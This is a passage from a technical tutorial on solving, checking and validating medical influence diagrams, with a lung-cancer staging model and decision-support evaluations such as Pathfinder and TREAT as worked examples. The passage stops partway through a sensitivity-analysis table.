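Suppose first that the doctor skips the biopsy. The probability of spread is 0.554 (0.5537 before rounding). Leaving costs aside, the two treatments give:

- surgery: 0.5537 × 1.1232 + 0.4463 × 5.6235 = 3.132 QALYs
- chemoradiotherapy: 0.5537 × 1.2250 + 0.4463 × 2.5872 = 1.833 QALYs

Surgery is better even though the cancer has probably spread. Operating on a patient with spread loses only 0.1018 QALYs, while not operating on a patient without it loses 3.0363. Chemoradiotherapy is therefore better only when the probability of spread is above 3.0363 / (3.0363 + 0.1018) = 0.968. Once the utilities include costs, the two losses become 0.2892 and 2.8489, and the threshold falls to 0.908.

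Now suppose that the doctor does the biopsy. Out of 1,000 patients with a positive CT, the average numbers are as follows.

| Biopsy result | Cancer has spread | No spread | Total | Probability of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 431.9 | 2.2 | 434.1 | 0.995 |
| Negative | 121.8 | 444.1 | 565.9 | 0.215 |
| All patients | 553.7 | 446.3 | 1,000 | 0.554 |

A positive result takes the probability of spread above both thresholds, and a negative one takes it far below them. The expected utilities, before subtracting the harm and price of the biopsy itself, are:

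| What the doctor knows | Surgery | Chemoradiotherapy | Surgery, with costs | Chemoradiotherapy, with costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive CT only | 3.132 | 1.833 | 2.806 | 1.695 |
| Positive CT, positive biopsy | 1.146 | 1.232 | 0.821 | 1.094 |
| Positive CT, negative biopsy | 4.655 | 2.294 | 4.329 | 2.156 |

The best treatment policy is therefore chemoradiotherapy after a positive biopsy and surgery after a negative one. This policy gives 0.4341 × 1.232 + 0.5659 × 4.655 = 3.169 QALYs, and the biopsy's small harm doesn't change the third decimal. Surgery without a biopsy gives 3.132, so the biopsy adds 0.037 QALYs, or about two weeks in full health. With costs included, it adds 0.116.

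### What an observation is worth

The value of observing something is the expected utility of the best strategy with the observation minus that of the best strategy without it. An observation has value only if at least one of its results would change what the decision maker does. Here all the benefit comes from the positive result, since the doctor would have operated anyway after a negative one. Out of 1,000 patients, 432 with spread get the treatment that suits them better instead of surgery, which gains 44 QALYs. About two patients who needed surgery don't get it, which loses nearly 7. A false positive rate of only half a percent cancels about 15% of the benefit.

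When the diagram includes costs, most of the gain from the biopsy is financial. The biopsy costs €80 but spares 43% of patients an operation that costs €5,622 more than the alternative, which saves €2,440 per patient on average. A hospital that cares only about its patients' health has a much weaker reason to do the biopsy than the ministry does.

A builder can find the value of a perfect test by adding an information arrow from the cancer to the treatment decision and solving the diagram again. With this arrow, the doctor always picks the right treatment, and the expected utility is 0.5537 × 1.2250 + 0.4463 × 5.6235 = 3.188 QALYs. This is 0.056 more than surgery for everybody (0.160 more with costs). No test for spread can be worth more than that in this model, and the biopsy already achieves two thirds of it. The calculation takes a minute and can save a builder from modelling tests that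 could never be worth using.

### How software does it

Shachter's algorithm, in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, makes the same calculation by removing nodes from the graph until only one number is left. It removes a chance node by averaging over it and a decision node by maximising over it. In the lung diagram, it can't remove the cancer node first, because that node has an arrow to the biopsy result, which the doctor will see. It first reverses the arrow using Bayes's rule, which produces the 0.995 and 0.215 in the table above. The reversal also adds an arrow from the biopsy decision to the cancer node. The algorithm can then average over the cancer, maximise over the treatment, average over the biopsy result and maximise over the biopsy decision.

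Luque, Diez and Disdier, in *Influence diagrams for medical decision problems*, object that reversing arrows takes many divisions and often adds irrelevant variables to a policy. They prefer a form of variable elimination, which multiplies and adds the tables without reversing arrows. The divisions are unnecessary because they don't change which option is best. After a positive biopsy, for example, you can compare the total QALYs of the 434 patients under each treatment without dividing by 434 to get the average per patient.

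Both methods get harder to run as decisions are added, because the table for the last decision has to cover everything the decision maker remembers. The software can drop any of this information that is irrelevant. In Jensen and Nielsen's example, a poker player is deciding whether to match an opponent's bet. The player's first two hands no longer matter once the final hand is known. But the number of cards the player changed still matters, because the opponent saw it before betting, so the bet is evidence of how the opponent interpreted it.

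Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain that the default method in the software package GeNIe computes the expected utility of every feasible strategy but assumes that the decision maker forgets nothing. Hugin's default method changes one policy at a time until no single change improves the strategy, so it may miss the best strategy if the decision maker can forget things.

Terho and colleagues turn the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each option in each situation gets a variable that is 1 if the strategy includes it and 0 if not, and a general-purpose solver looks for the best combination. This works even if the decision maker forgets things. The method can also maximise something other than average utility across all cases, such as average utility in the worst 20% of cases, which might suit a patient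 who fears a bad outcome more than most patients do.

The experiments used a computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per problem. One set of problems was about inspecting and repairing a turbine, with nine chance nodes and two decisions. With six states per chance node, these problems have about 90 million combinations, and the new formulation solved all 50 randomly generated examples in just over five minutes on average. The strongest earlier formulation of this kind ran out of memory at five states. In another set, an oil company chose which geological tests to run before drilling. The earlier formulations could handle six tests, while the new one could handle seven but ran out of memory at eight.

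The oil company chose all its tests at the start. Terho and colleagues found that the best earlier formulation was more efficient than their own when each result can inform the choice of the next test, as it does for a lung patient. A builder with a long sequence of tests should probably try more than one method.

### What MEDIASTINET recommends

The full lung-cancer diagram has 186,624 scenarios and about 2.4 × 10¹¹ possible strategies for its tests. Luque and colleagues solved it by variable elimination, once with costs and once without.

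The table for the treatment decision has 15,552 columns. There are two CT results, three possible results for each of the five other tests (positive, negative and none), and 32 combinations of choices about which tests to do, and 2 × 3⁵ × 32 = 15,552. But the results already show which tests the doctor did, so only one column in 32, or 486, can ever occur. Once the earlier decisions follow their own best policies, far fewer remain. Luque, Arias and Díez (2017), in *Synthesis of Strategies in Influence Diagrams*, describe an algorithm that keeps only the reachable situations and draws them as a tree. For MEDIASTINET with costs, the tree has five endpoints:

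```
CT positive: biopsy
    positive: chemoradiotherapy
    negative: airway ultrasound
        positive: chemoradiotherapy
        negative: surgery
CT negative: airway ultrasound
    positive: chemoradiotherapy
    negative: surgery
```

The strategy that ignores costs uses many more tests. After a positive CT, the patient has the biopsy and both ultrasound examinations. After a negative CT, a PET scan replaces the biopsy. If the biopsy or PET is positive, the patient has a mediastinoscopy only if both ultrasounds are negative. If the biopsy or PET is negative, the patient has a mediastinoscopy only if the ultrasounds disagree. When there is a mediastinoscopy, its result determines the treatment.

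The thresholds from the simplified case explain much of the difference. Among patients with a positive CT, the airway ultrasound finds 92.5% of cancers and gives a false positive in 0.5% of patients without spread. For patients with a negative biopsy, 21.5% of whom still have cancer in the middle nodes, the ultrasound is worth doing because it improves treatment by an average of 0.046, which is more than the 0.021 subtracted for doing the test.

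After a positive biopsy, the probability of spread is 0.995. A negative ultrasound would lower it to 0.936, still above the 0.908 threshold for chemoradiotherapy, so the patient would have chemoradiotherapy whatever the ultrasound showed, and the €620 spent on it would be wasted. If costs don't count, the threshold is 0.968, so the same negative result would justify surgery and the ultrasound becomes useful.

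These figures rely on the assumption, also used in MEDIASTINET, that the ultrasound is no more likely to miss a cancer the biopsy missed than one the biopsy found. If both tests tend to miss the same hard-to-reach nodes, the ultrasound is worth less than 0.046.

### Setting numbers to extremes

A diagram can produce a sensible-looking strategy and still contain mistakes, so it helps to test it on cases where the right answer is obvious. Luque and colleagues did this by solving the diagram without costs. They expected the strategy to include expensive tests that it had previously left out, and it did. The simplified lung case allows several checks with exact answers.

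| Change | Correct result | Likely mistake if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Make the biopsy perfectly accurate | It adds 0.056 QALYs, the same as knowing about the spread | No information arrow from the result to the treatment |
| Make the biopsy positive in half of all patients, with or without spread | It lowers expected utility by its harm, 0.0001 | The harm has the wrong sign |
| Set the probability of spread to 0 | Surgery without a biopsy, 5.624 QALYs | Someone has swapped entries in the utility table |
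| Set the probability of spread to 1 | Chemoradiotherapy without a biopsy, 1.225 QALYs | The same |
| Set λ to €1 per QALY | Chemoradiotherapy without a biopsy, because it is cheapest | The costs don't reach the utility |

Mistakes in units can be just as damaging. If the builder forgot to divide the costs by €30,000, surgery would lose 9,764 QALYs, and the diagram would recommend the cheapest treatment for every patient, with no biopsy. Checking that expected utilities fall within a believable range can reveal such mistakes. In this model, any expected utility above 5.75 or below zero must be wrong, since the longest life expectancy in the table is 5.75 QALYs.

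### Checking probabilities with typical patients

The next check, which needs no utilities, is to enter the findings of a typical patient, let the software calculate the probability of disease, and ask the expert whether the result is reasonable. In MEDIASTINET, the probability of spread is 0.30 before any test and 0.215 after a positive CT followed by a negative biopsy.

This check exposes tables with their rows or states in the wrong order. If somebody entered the biopsy's specificity of 99.5% as the chance of a positive result in patients without spread, a positive biopsy would lower the probability of spread from 0.554 to 0.493, which any doctor would notice. The Elvira software colours the arrows to make such errors visible. An arrow is red if higher values of one variable make higher values of the other more likely, blue if they make them less likely, and purple if the direction varies.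 The arrow from a treatment to the utility can be purple, because a treatment may help sick patients and harm healthy ones, but an arrow from a disease to its test should be red.

When entering findings, the builder has to know what the software is computing. Luque and Díez distinguish two questions. The first is what doctors should do if they know the cancer has spread, and the answer is chemoradiotherapy for everyone. The second is what happens to patients with spread when doctors follow the best strategy without knowing about it. In that case, 78% get chemoradiotherapy and 22% have surgery because the biopsy missed the spread. Elvira computes the answer to the second question, so a builder who expects an answer to the first could mistake the 22% for a fault.

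### Forcing the option that loses

Experts often ask why a model's best strategy leaves out an option they would have chosen. While Luque and Díez were building a medical diagram, their expert asked this about a certain test. The software, Elvira, couldn't show them the probability of disease after a positive result, because nobody had the test under the best strategy. They added a feature that lets the user impose a policy on one decision and optimises the rest. With the test imposed, they saw that even a positive result left the probability of disease below the treatment threshold, so the test couldn't change the treatment and leaving it out was correct.

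The same method can show that a model is wrong. If the probability crosses the threshold after a positive result but the recommended treatment doesn't change, the information arrow is probably missing. If the treatment changes but testing still has a lower expected utility than not testing, the values to check are the test's cost, its harm and the utilities of the treatments.

### Reading the finished policy

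Options that never appear in the diagram's solution are worth checking. Bielza, Fernández del Pozo and Lucas (2008), in *Explaining clinical decisions by extracting regularity patterns*, studied a solved diagram for treating non-Hodgkin lymphoma of the stomach. There were 24 possible treatment combinations, but only 14 appeared in the solution for the 480 situations the diagram covered. Palliative surgery, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, never appeared, even for patients with a very poor outlook who might have benefited from it. They concluded that the diagram was biased towards attempting a cure.

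A correct diagram can also include an option that it never recommends. MEDIASTINET, for example, never recommends leaving the cancer untreated. Patients without treatment get 0.42 QALYs if the cancer has spread and 2.08 if it hasn't. Chemoradiotherapy gives 1.087 and 2.449 even after subtracting its cost, so it is better than no treatment whatever the probability of spread.

When a recommendation looks wrong, it helps to compare its expected value with that of the next-best option. *Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams* (Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas, 2022) uses the example of a farmer who inspects a wheat field and decides how much fungicide to apply against mildew. The best policy is to do nothing if the crop looks very good, and otherwise to spray when the mildew looks moderate or severe. Doing nothing about severe mildew seems like a mistake, but for a crop that looks very good the paper's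 tables give an expected value of 8.39 for doing nothing and 8.38 for moderate spraying, so a tiny change in any of several numbers would reverse the advice.

The final check is for situations that can't happen. The probability of a positive result without a biopsy should be zero, and so should the probability of "no result" after a biopsy. If either is above zero, the rows for skipped tests are wrong. Software may still list a treatment for these situations because every column of the table needs an entry, but that treatment is meaningless. Experts can waste a lot of time reviewing those columns, which is a good reason to show them the tree instead of the full table.

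## Comparing the recommendations with a gold standard

So far the builder has only checked that the diagram does what they meant it to do. Its recommendations may still be bad, because the builder's beliefs about the world may be wrong. To find out, the builder has to compare the recommendations with answers from another source.

1. Collect past cases that nobody used to build or adjust the diagram, and write down what the decision maker knew in each.
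2. Choose the standard, such as confirmed outcomes, the judgement of an expert panel or an accepted guideline.
3. Solve the diagram for each case. If people will judge the answers, hide which ones came from the diagram.
4. Measure how often the answers differ and how much the differences matter.
5. Trace each disagreement to the graph, a probability or a utility, and correct whatever is wrong.
6. Test the corrected diagram on new cases, because the old ones have now helped to build it.

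Many builders never compare their diagram's recommendations with a gold standard. Researchers had validated only 8.7% of the prognostic models in an obstetrics review cited by Hill and colleagues.

### Choosing the cases and the standard

The test cases should resemble those the diagram will be used on, including the awkward ones, so taking them in the order they arrived is safer than letting someone pick them. A small test leaves a lot of doubt, since a diagram that agrees with the standard in 45 of 50 cases could have a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Cases from another hospital are a harder test. In *Analysis of prognostic factors for survival after curative resections*, a Bayesian network that predicted five-year survival from kidney cancer had an AUC of 0.878 on its test patients and 0.838 on an external group.

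Confirmed outcomes are the most objective standard. In the lung case, a surgeon can remove the lymph nodes and a pathologist can look for cancer in them. But a good decision can have a bad outcome. Out of 1,000 patients with a positive CT, surgeons following the best strategy in the simplified case would operate on 122 whose cancer has spread and deny surgery to 2 whose cancer hasn't. So even if every number in the diagram were right, the pathologist's findings would contradict the diagram's recommendation in 12% of cases. This matters a lot when people judge a model by a few memorable failures, but less when the builder compares two models on many cases, because bad luck affects both.

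An expert panel avoids this problem if its members see only what the decision maker knew at the time. But experts make mistakes and disagree with each other, so each should answer alone before any discussion, and the builder should report how often they agree. If two specialists choose the same treatment in 85% of cases, a diagram whose recommendations match each specialist's choices in 85% of cases matches them about as well as they match each other.

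A guideline is the easiest standard to apply, but if every departure from it counts as a mistake, the comparison can't show that a diagram improves on it. The pneumologist who helped build MEDIASTINET was surprised that it recommended a needle biopsy after every positive CT, because this differs from current practice. The pneumologist agreed with the recommended treatments and thought that specialists should discuss the biopsy, which is cheap and could spare many patients an expensive ultrasound. Luque and colleagues consider this advice the main novelty of their study, but a comparison with current practice would have counted it as an error.

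### Measuring agreement, calibration and loss

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the diagram's recommendation matches the gold standard, but a useless model can score well on it. If 90 of 100 patients should have surgery, a model that recommends surgery for everybody is right 90% of the time. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, as it is for this model.

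Accuracy can also hide differences between models. *Construction of a Bayesian network-based risk prediction model for hepatocellular carcinoma* compares two ways of predicting liver cancer in patients with cirrhosis. The Bayesian network had an accuracy of 94.0% and the ordinary regression model 93.4%, but the network detected 84% of the cancers and the regression model 73%. The network correctly identified only 74% of patients without cancer. Its accuracy at the cut-off that gave these rates would have to lie between 74% and 84%, so the 94% must come from a different cut-off.

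Two models with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose three models choose treatments for 100 lung patients, and we judge their choices by whether the cancer had spread. In the simplified lung case, operating on a patient whose cancer has spread loses 0.289 QALYs, and withholding surgery from a patient whose cancer has not spread loses 2.849, with costs converted to QALYs.

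| Model | Correct | Surgery despite spread | No surgery, no spread | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 2.9 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 10 | 28.5 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 5.8 |

A and B are equally accurate, but B's mistakes cause ten times as much loss as A's. C makes twice as many mistakes as B but causes only a fifth as much loss.

If the standard is a set of probabilities instead of a known fact, the builder can calculate what Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, call the inferential loss:

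loss = EU(option the standard favours) − EU(option the model favours).

Both expected utilities use the standard's probabilities, so the loss is zero whenever the model and the standard recommend the same option. Suppose an expert panel puts the probability of spread after a negative biopsy at 0.215. A model that gives 0.60 is badly wrong, but 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.908, so the model still recommends surgery and its loss is zero. A model that gives 0.95 recommends chemoradiotherapy, and its loss is 4.329 − 2.156 = 2.173. The loss is small when the panel's probability is near the threshold. If the panel gives 0.93 and the model gives 0.89, they recommend different treatments, but the loss is only 0.07.

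An error that causes no loss today may matter to a ministry with a different willingness to pay, because its threshold will be different. The builder should therefore check calibration as well as loss. In the lung case, this means checking whether surgeons find cancer in the middle nodes of about 21.5% of the patients they operate on after a negative biopsy.

The AUC can't replace this check, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose a mistake halved every probability of spread in the lung model. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the probability after a positive biopsy would fall from 0.995 to about 0.50, and the model would recommend surgery for everybody. *External Validation and Clinical Impact of the Barcelona Predictive Models* reports a milder case, in which a model for predicting significant prostate cancer ranked men about equally well at three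 centres but was less well calibrated at one of them.

*Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises researchers to report calibration and a decision curve analysis along with the AUC. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit, which is a rough version of expected utility that needs only a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients.

In the lung case, a true positive is a patient with spread who avoids an operation because of the biopsy, and a false positive is a patient without spread who misses one because of it. At the threshold of 0.908, each false positive offsets nearly ten true positives. The biopsy gives 431.9 true positives and 2.2 false positives per 1,000 patients, so the net benefit is 0.41. Multiplying this by 0.289, the gain from each operation avoided, gives 0.118. Subtracting 0.003 for the biopsy itself leaves 0.116,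 the same result as solving the diagram. At the three prostate centres, the net benefit of the two Barcelona models corresponded to 10–14% fewer MRI scans and 17–24% fewer biopsies.

### How Pathfinder was tested

Heckerman and Nathwani compared the older version of Pathfinder, the lymph-node system, with the newer one that includes dependencies among the findings. Nathwani, a pathologist, had supplied the probabilities for both.

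The researchers took cases in sequence from a library of referrals that community pathologists had sent to Nathwani, so the cases were probably at least as hard as the ones a non-specialist would want help with. They rejected a case only if the slides were missing or the tissue wasn't from a lymph node. They selected more than 100 cases but had time for only the first 53. A community pathologist looked at the slides and entered the findings into both versions.

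For each case, Nathwani saw the findings and two unlabeled sets of probabilities in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how well each set matched his own beliefs. The older version's probabilities averaged 7.99 and the newer version's 8.94, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

The researchers examined the 15 cases in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. The newer version had done better in 12 of them, and modelling the dependencies contributed to 8 of those 12. In three of the eight, the community pathologist had reported findings that were dependent. In the other five, modelling the dependencies helped indirectly, by letting Nathwani give better probabilities. For the older version, he had estimated how likely each colour of a large cell's cytoplasm was in each disease. For the newer one, he estimated this separately for each type of large cell,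 so he no longer had to average over the types in his head. Conditioning on other findings in this way was the most frequent cause of improvement, which is a good reason to include an intermediate variable that makes the expert's questions easier to answer.

Other improvements had nothing to do with the graph. In an earlier test, Nathwani had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most diseases, but he then saw them in unexpected places. He watched for them in his daily work for a year and gave better probabilities the second time. A bookkeeping mistake caused one of the three cases where the newer version did worse. When an expert raises a probability from zero, the tables that depend on it need new rows, and the researchers had missed some.

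To calculate the loss, they used Nathwani's own probabilities for the diseases as the standard, which he gave using only the community pathologist's list of findings. They decided against using the patient's true disease because non-specialists overlook or misread some findings, and in a separate study these errors had completely hidden the difference between the two versions. Having experts enter the findings was no better, because experts tend to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the findings that confirm it, which makes any system look good.

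They also needed a utility for every combination of true disease and diagnosis. Nathwani imagined having each disease and said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to avoid a given misdiagnosis. For minor harms, he said how much he would pay to avoid them, and the researchers converted the amounts at $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, for example, is equivalent to 5 micromorts. About 60 diseases gave some 3,600 combinations. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced these to 1,296, and breaking the utilities into parts removed more than 80% of the remaining questions. Assessing the utilities still took about 60 hours.

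| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Same diagnosis as the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The newer version made three more correct diagnoses, which reduced the average loss by 95%. At $20 per micromort, it was worth about $6,000 more per patient than the older one. It took about 40 extra hours to build, or about $16,000 at $400 an hour, so it would pay for itself after three cases.

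These results depend on very few patients. The mean and standard deviation of the older version's losses imply that a single case accounts for at least 47% of its total loss, and chance would produce a difference this large between the versions about 8% of the time. Heckerman and Nathwani's other conclusion, that the newer version is at least as accurate as the expert, is harder to accept, because a test on 53 cases could easily miss a real shortfall, and no system could have beaten Nathwani when his own answers were the standard.

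### Tracing disagreements to their causes

When a diagram's recommendation differs from the standard's, the builder can find the cause by replacing one part of the diagram at a time. The first step is to put in the standard's probabilities for the case and solve the diagram again. If the recommendation now matches, the fault is in the graph or the probability tables. Otherwise, it is probably in the utilities.

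Lucas and colleagues found a fault in the utilities of their model for choosing antibiotics in intensive care. The model recommended the same two antibiotics, piperacillin and amikacin, for a patient whose probability of pneumonia it estimated at 99% or more and for another whose probability it estimated at 1% or less. In both patients, the laboratory later found the bacterium that the model had ranked as most likely, but the utility depended only on whether the drugs would kill the suspected bacteria. The specialists thought the combination far too broad, because drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria encourage resistance.

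The researchers designed two new utility tables that penalised broad antibiotics, one with five levels of breadth and one with eight. The advice was often still too broad, and they suspected this was because the model tried to cover every possible bacterium, however unlikely. So they also tried ignoring any bacterium with a probability of 30% or less. They tested both utility tables, with and without the 30% cutoff, on the records of 38 patients from 1997 and 1998. A specialist who had helped to design the model judged the results. The table shows the specialist's verdicts on the model's first choice for each patient.

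| Version | Too broad | Good or similar | Too narrow | Unacceptable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels | 35 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five levels, 30% cut-off | 1 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Eight levels | 3 | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| Eight levels, 30% cut-off | 1 | 34 | 3 | 2 |

The result of the comparison depends on what the specialist is asked. The specialist judged 35 of the first version's 38 choices too broad but none unacceptable, so if the researchers had asked only about acceptability, they would have had no reason to change the model. They preferred the version with five levels and the cut-off, although the eight-level version did slightly better on first choices. They probably did so because its second and third choices were better. The specialist rejected 21 of the 114 treatments suggested by the eight-level version, but only 5 of the 114 suggested by the five-level version.

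The cut-off is a crude fix, because a bacterium with a probability of 25% can still kill the patient. A better utility table would weigh that risk against resistance. The specialist chose the 30% figure after studying the model's results for some patients, and if any of them were among the 38, the test included cases used to set the cut-off. The test would also have been more convincing if the specialist had judged a mixture of the model's choices and the treatments doctors had actually prescribed, without knowing which was which.

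Experts may approve of a model's structure but misjudge how well it will predict. Hill and colleagues tested their network for dangerous causes of back pain using four of the seven kinds of validation in a published framework. The other three need a comparable model, and none existed. They compared the network with the literature, asked five outside spinal experts about its structure and content, and ran it on 19 patient cases and variations of them with extra symptoms. They measured agreement between the outside experts and the network's builders with a coefficient similar to kappa.

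| Condition | Expert agreement | AUC on the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed nerves at the base of the spine (cauda equina syndrome) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other growth | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the network was poor at identifying infections and nerve root conditions, even though the experts agreed almost perfectly with those parts of the network. The perfect score for inflammatory conditions means little because there were very few such cases. Sixteen of the 19 cases came from the same published framework of warning signs that the team had used to check the network's structure, so the two checks were not independent.

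The team could explain most of the failures. The original experts had linked fractures to bladder problems and numbness, which are not signs of a fracture according to the literature, and had left out cancer and severe pain, which are. Recordings showed that they had discussed the difference between fractures from an injury and fractures from disease, but the final graph didn't include this distinction. For nerve root conditions, only one of the seven factors in the NICE guideline remained after the rounds of ranking, because the experts were concentrating on more dangerous illnesses.

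The builder can test whether the graph is the problem by trying another graph on the same data. *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* (Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013) compares two graphs on an English database of lung cancer patients. The graph that clinicians drew had an AUC of 0.75 for survival, while one that an algorithm learned, with the order of events fixed in advance, had an AUC of 0.81. The clinicians had probably missed some relations that matter for prediction. But a higher AUC doesn't guarantee that the learned graph gives the right effect for each treatment, and the decision depends on those effects.

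### Experts who judge their own models

MEDIASTINET and the pneumonia model were each judged by someone who had helped to build it. For Pathfinder, Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the utilities, the ratings and the standard. Rocchi and colleagues describe a cancer network whose predictions clinicians could check against statements they had provided themselves.

Such tests can't show whether the advice is right, but they are still useful. A diagram combines thousands of numbers, and the tests check whether the result matches what the expert would say about a whole patient. Both Pathfinder versions came from the same expert, so the comparison between them is fair even if some of the expert's beliefs are wrong.

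Using several experts helps less if they were trained in the same way. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* describes a network for a kind of brain radiosurgery. One physician adjusted its graph and four others approved it, and the network made some of the same errors as physicians. The judges should therefore include people from other hospitals who did not help build the model, and the builder should add confirmed outcomes wherever they exist. Luque and colleagues suggest an expert panel for MEDIASTINET, and they have published the model so that anyone who disagrees with it can enter different numbers and see whether the strategy changes.

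### Outcomes of options that nobody chose

Past records show only what happened after the treatment each patient received. If the diagram recommends surgery for a patient who had chemoradiotherapy, nobody knows how the operation would have gone. Comparing the diagram's recommendations with the doctors' decisions doesn't solve this, because the doctors may have been wrong.

Off-policy evaluation can sometimes estimate how well a strategy would have done from records of a different one. It uses only the patients who happened to receive what the diagram recommends, and it gives more weight to those whose doctors rarely chose that option:

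value of the strategy = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ / bᵢ

n is the total number of patients, yᵢ is the outcome for patient i, and bᵢ is the share of similar patients who received the recommended option. The sum covers only patients who received the recommended option.

Suppose a diagram recommended open surgery for all 700 patients in the kidney stone study. Of the 357 with small stones, 87 had open surgery, so each stands for 4.1 patients. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had it, so each stands for 1.3. The 81 successes with small stones and 192 with large ones then count as about 583 successes out of 700, or 83.3%. The adjustment formula gave the same figure, and both calculations depend on the same conditions.

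The method works badly when doctors rarely did what the diagram recommends. If only one in 50 similar patients received the option, that patient counts 50 times, and a single death can change the result. If nobody received it, the records can't be used to estimate its effect. This is a problem for MEDIASTINET, because its most interesting advice differs from current practice.

### Testing the advice in use

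A cluster randomised trial, which van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for predictive models, avoids these problems. TREAT, a system for choosing antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, was tested in one. It uses a Bayesian network to predict the infection and weighs each drug's benefits against its drawbacks, including future resistance. The researchers randomised whole hospital wards in Israel, Italy and Germany because a doctor who learned from the system while treating one patient might also treat the next one differently. Doctors on the TREAT wards saw its advice but made the final choice.

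*Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) reports that significantly more patients received an appropriate antibiotic, hospital stays were shorter, and doctors used fewer broad-spectrum drugs. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month.

Most trials of this kind will have the same weakness. In the simplified lung case, the biopsy adds only 0.037 QALYs per patient, while life expectancy varies by several years depending on whether the cancer has spread. A trial would need more than 50,000 patients in each group to detect that gain reliably. But the biopsy also lowers the share of patients who have surgery even though their cancer has spread, from 55% to 12%, and a trial with a few dozen patients could detect that. The builder can then use the diagram to work out how many QALYs this change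 adds, as long as the utilities are right.

Even in a trial, the gold standard may be missing for many patients. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* covers 511 patients with suspected infections on an acute ward, but laboratory tests confirmed an infection in only 162. For the rest, it's hard to say which antibiotic was right. The study compared TREAT with the best possible use of the local guidelines as well as with the doctors' choices, which helps to show whether a hospital needs the system or only needs its doctors to follow its existing guidelines.

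A trial tests the whole system, including whether doctors follow its advice. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* reports a trial on 134 German wards with 5,056 patients who had staphylococcus bacteria in their blood. Deaths in hospital were no worse with the system than without it. For the most dangerous species, though, the trial couldn't establish that deaths and relapses within 90 days were no worse. Doctors liked the system but reported using it little. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a randomised rollout of an alert for septic shock, in which the main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other. Neither system was an influence diagram, but a trial of one could give similar results. If a trial finds no effect, the builder should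 first check how often doctors followed the advice, because even a correct diagram will have no effect if nobody uses it.

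## Finding which numbers would change the decision

A diagram can do well against a gold standard and still contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. In the lung case, the published interval for the biopsy's sensitivity runs from 41% to 98.5%. Many of a diagram's numbers could be badly wrong without changing the recommendation, so the builder doesn't need to pin down every one. The next step is to find those that could change it.

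### A different value or a different choice

In the lung case, varying either of two life expectancies over its interval changes the expected utility of the best strategy by almost the same amount, ignoring costs. Life expectancy for patients without spread who have surgery is 5.75 QALYs, with an interval of 5.36 to 6.14, and over that interval the strategy's expected utility rises from 2.999 to 3.338 QALYs. Life expectancy for patients with spread who have chemoradiotherapy is 1.25 QALYs, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.64, and the same strategy's expected utility rises from 3.004 to 3.334 QALYs.

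Longer life after surgery doesn't change the decision, because it helps both the patients who have a biopsy first and those who go straight to surgery. The biopsy stays ahead by 0.036 to 0.038 QALYs throughout. But if patients with spread have only 0.86 QALYs after chemoradiotherapy, the biopsy strategy is 0.128 QALYs worse than operating on everybody.

The doctor is choosing between strategies, so only changes that alter their order matter. A number that raises or lowers the value of every strategy by the same amount doesn't change the order, though it may still matter for another question, such as how many years of life a hospital's lung surgery adds.

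Bhattacharjya and Shachter use Howard's names for the two ways of varying a number. An "open loop" analysis keeps the strategy fixed, and a "closed loop" analysis solves the diagram again for each new value. With the 0.86, the open loop analysis gives 3.004 and the closed loop analysis gives 3.132, because the best strategy is now surgery for everybody. Patients would lose the difference, 0.128, if doctors kept following the old advice.

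### Straight lines and kinks

Thresholds are easy to find because the expected utility of a fixed strategy is a linear function of any one parameter. The probability of each complete course of events is a product of one number from each probability table, so a parameter t appears in it at most once. Expected utility is the sum of these products, each multiplied by a utility, so it has the form a + bt.

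The other probabilities in the same row have to change too, since the row must still add up to 1. The usual approach is to keep them in proportion. If the parameter moves from t₀ to t, every other probability p in the row becomes

p × (1 − t) / (1 − t₀).

In the umbrella problem, suppose that on rainy days the forecast is rainy 60% of the time, cloudy 37% and sunny 3%. If the 60% rises to 70%, the other two shrink by a quarter, to about 28% and 2%. They are still linear in t, the probability being varied, so expected utility is too.

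The rule fails when one number appears in two tables. If the doctor could repeat the biopsy and the model used the same sensitivity both times, the products would contain the square of that sensitivity. The rule also fails for the willingness to pay, λ, because expected utility is linear in 1/λ, not in λ.

Each strategy therefore has its own line. If c is the biopsy's specificity, the four strategies worth considering in the lung case have these expected utilities, ignoring costs:

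| Strategy | Expected utility in QALYs |
|---|---|
| Surgery for everybody | 3.1317 |
| Chemoradiotherapy for everybody | 1.8330 |
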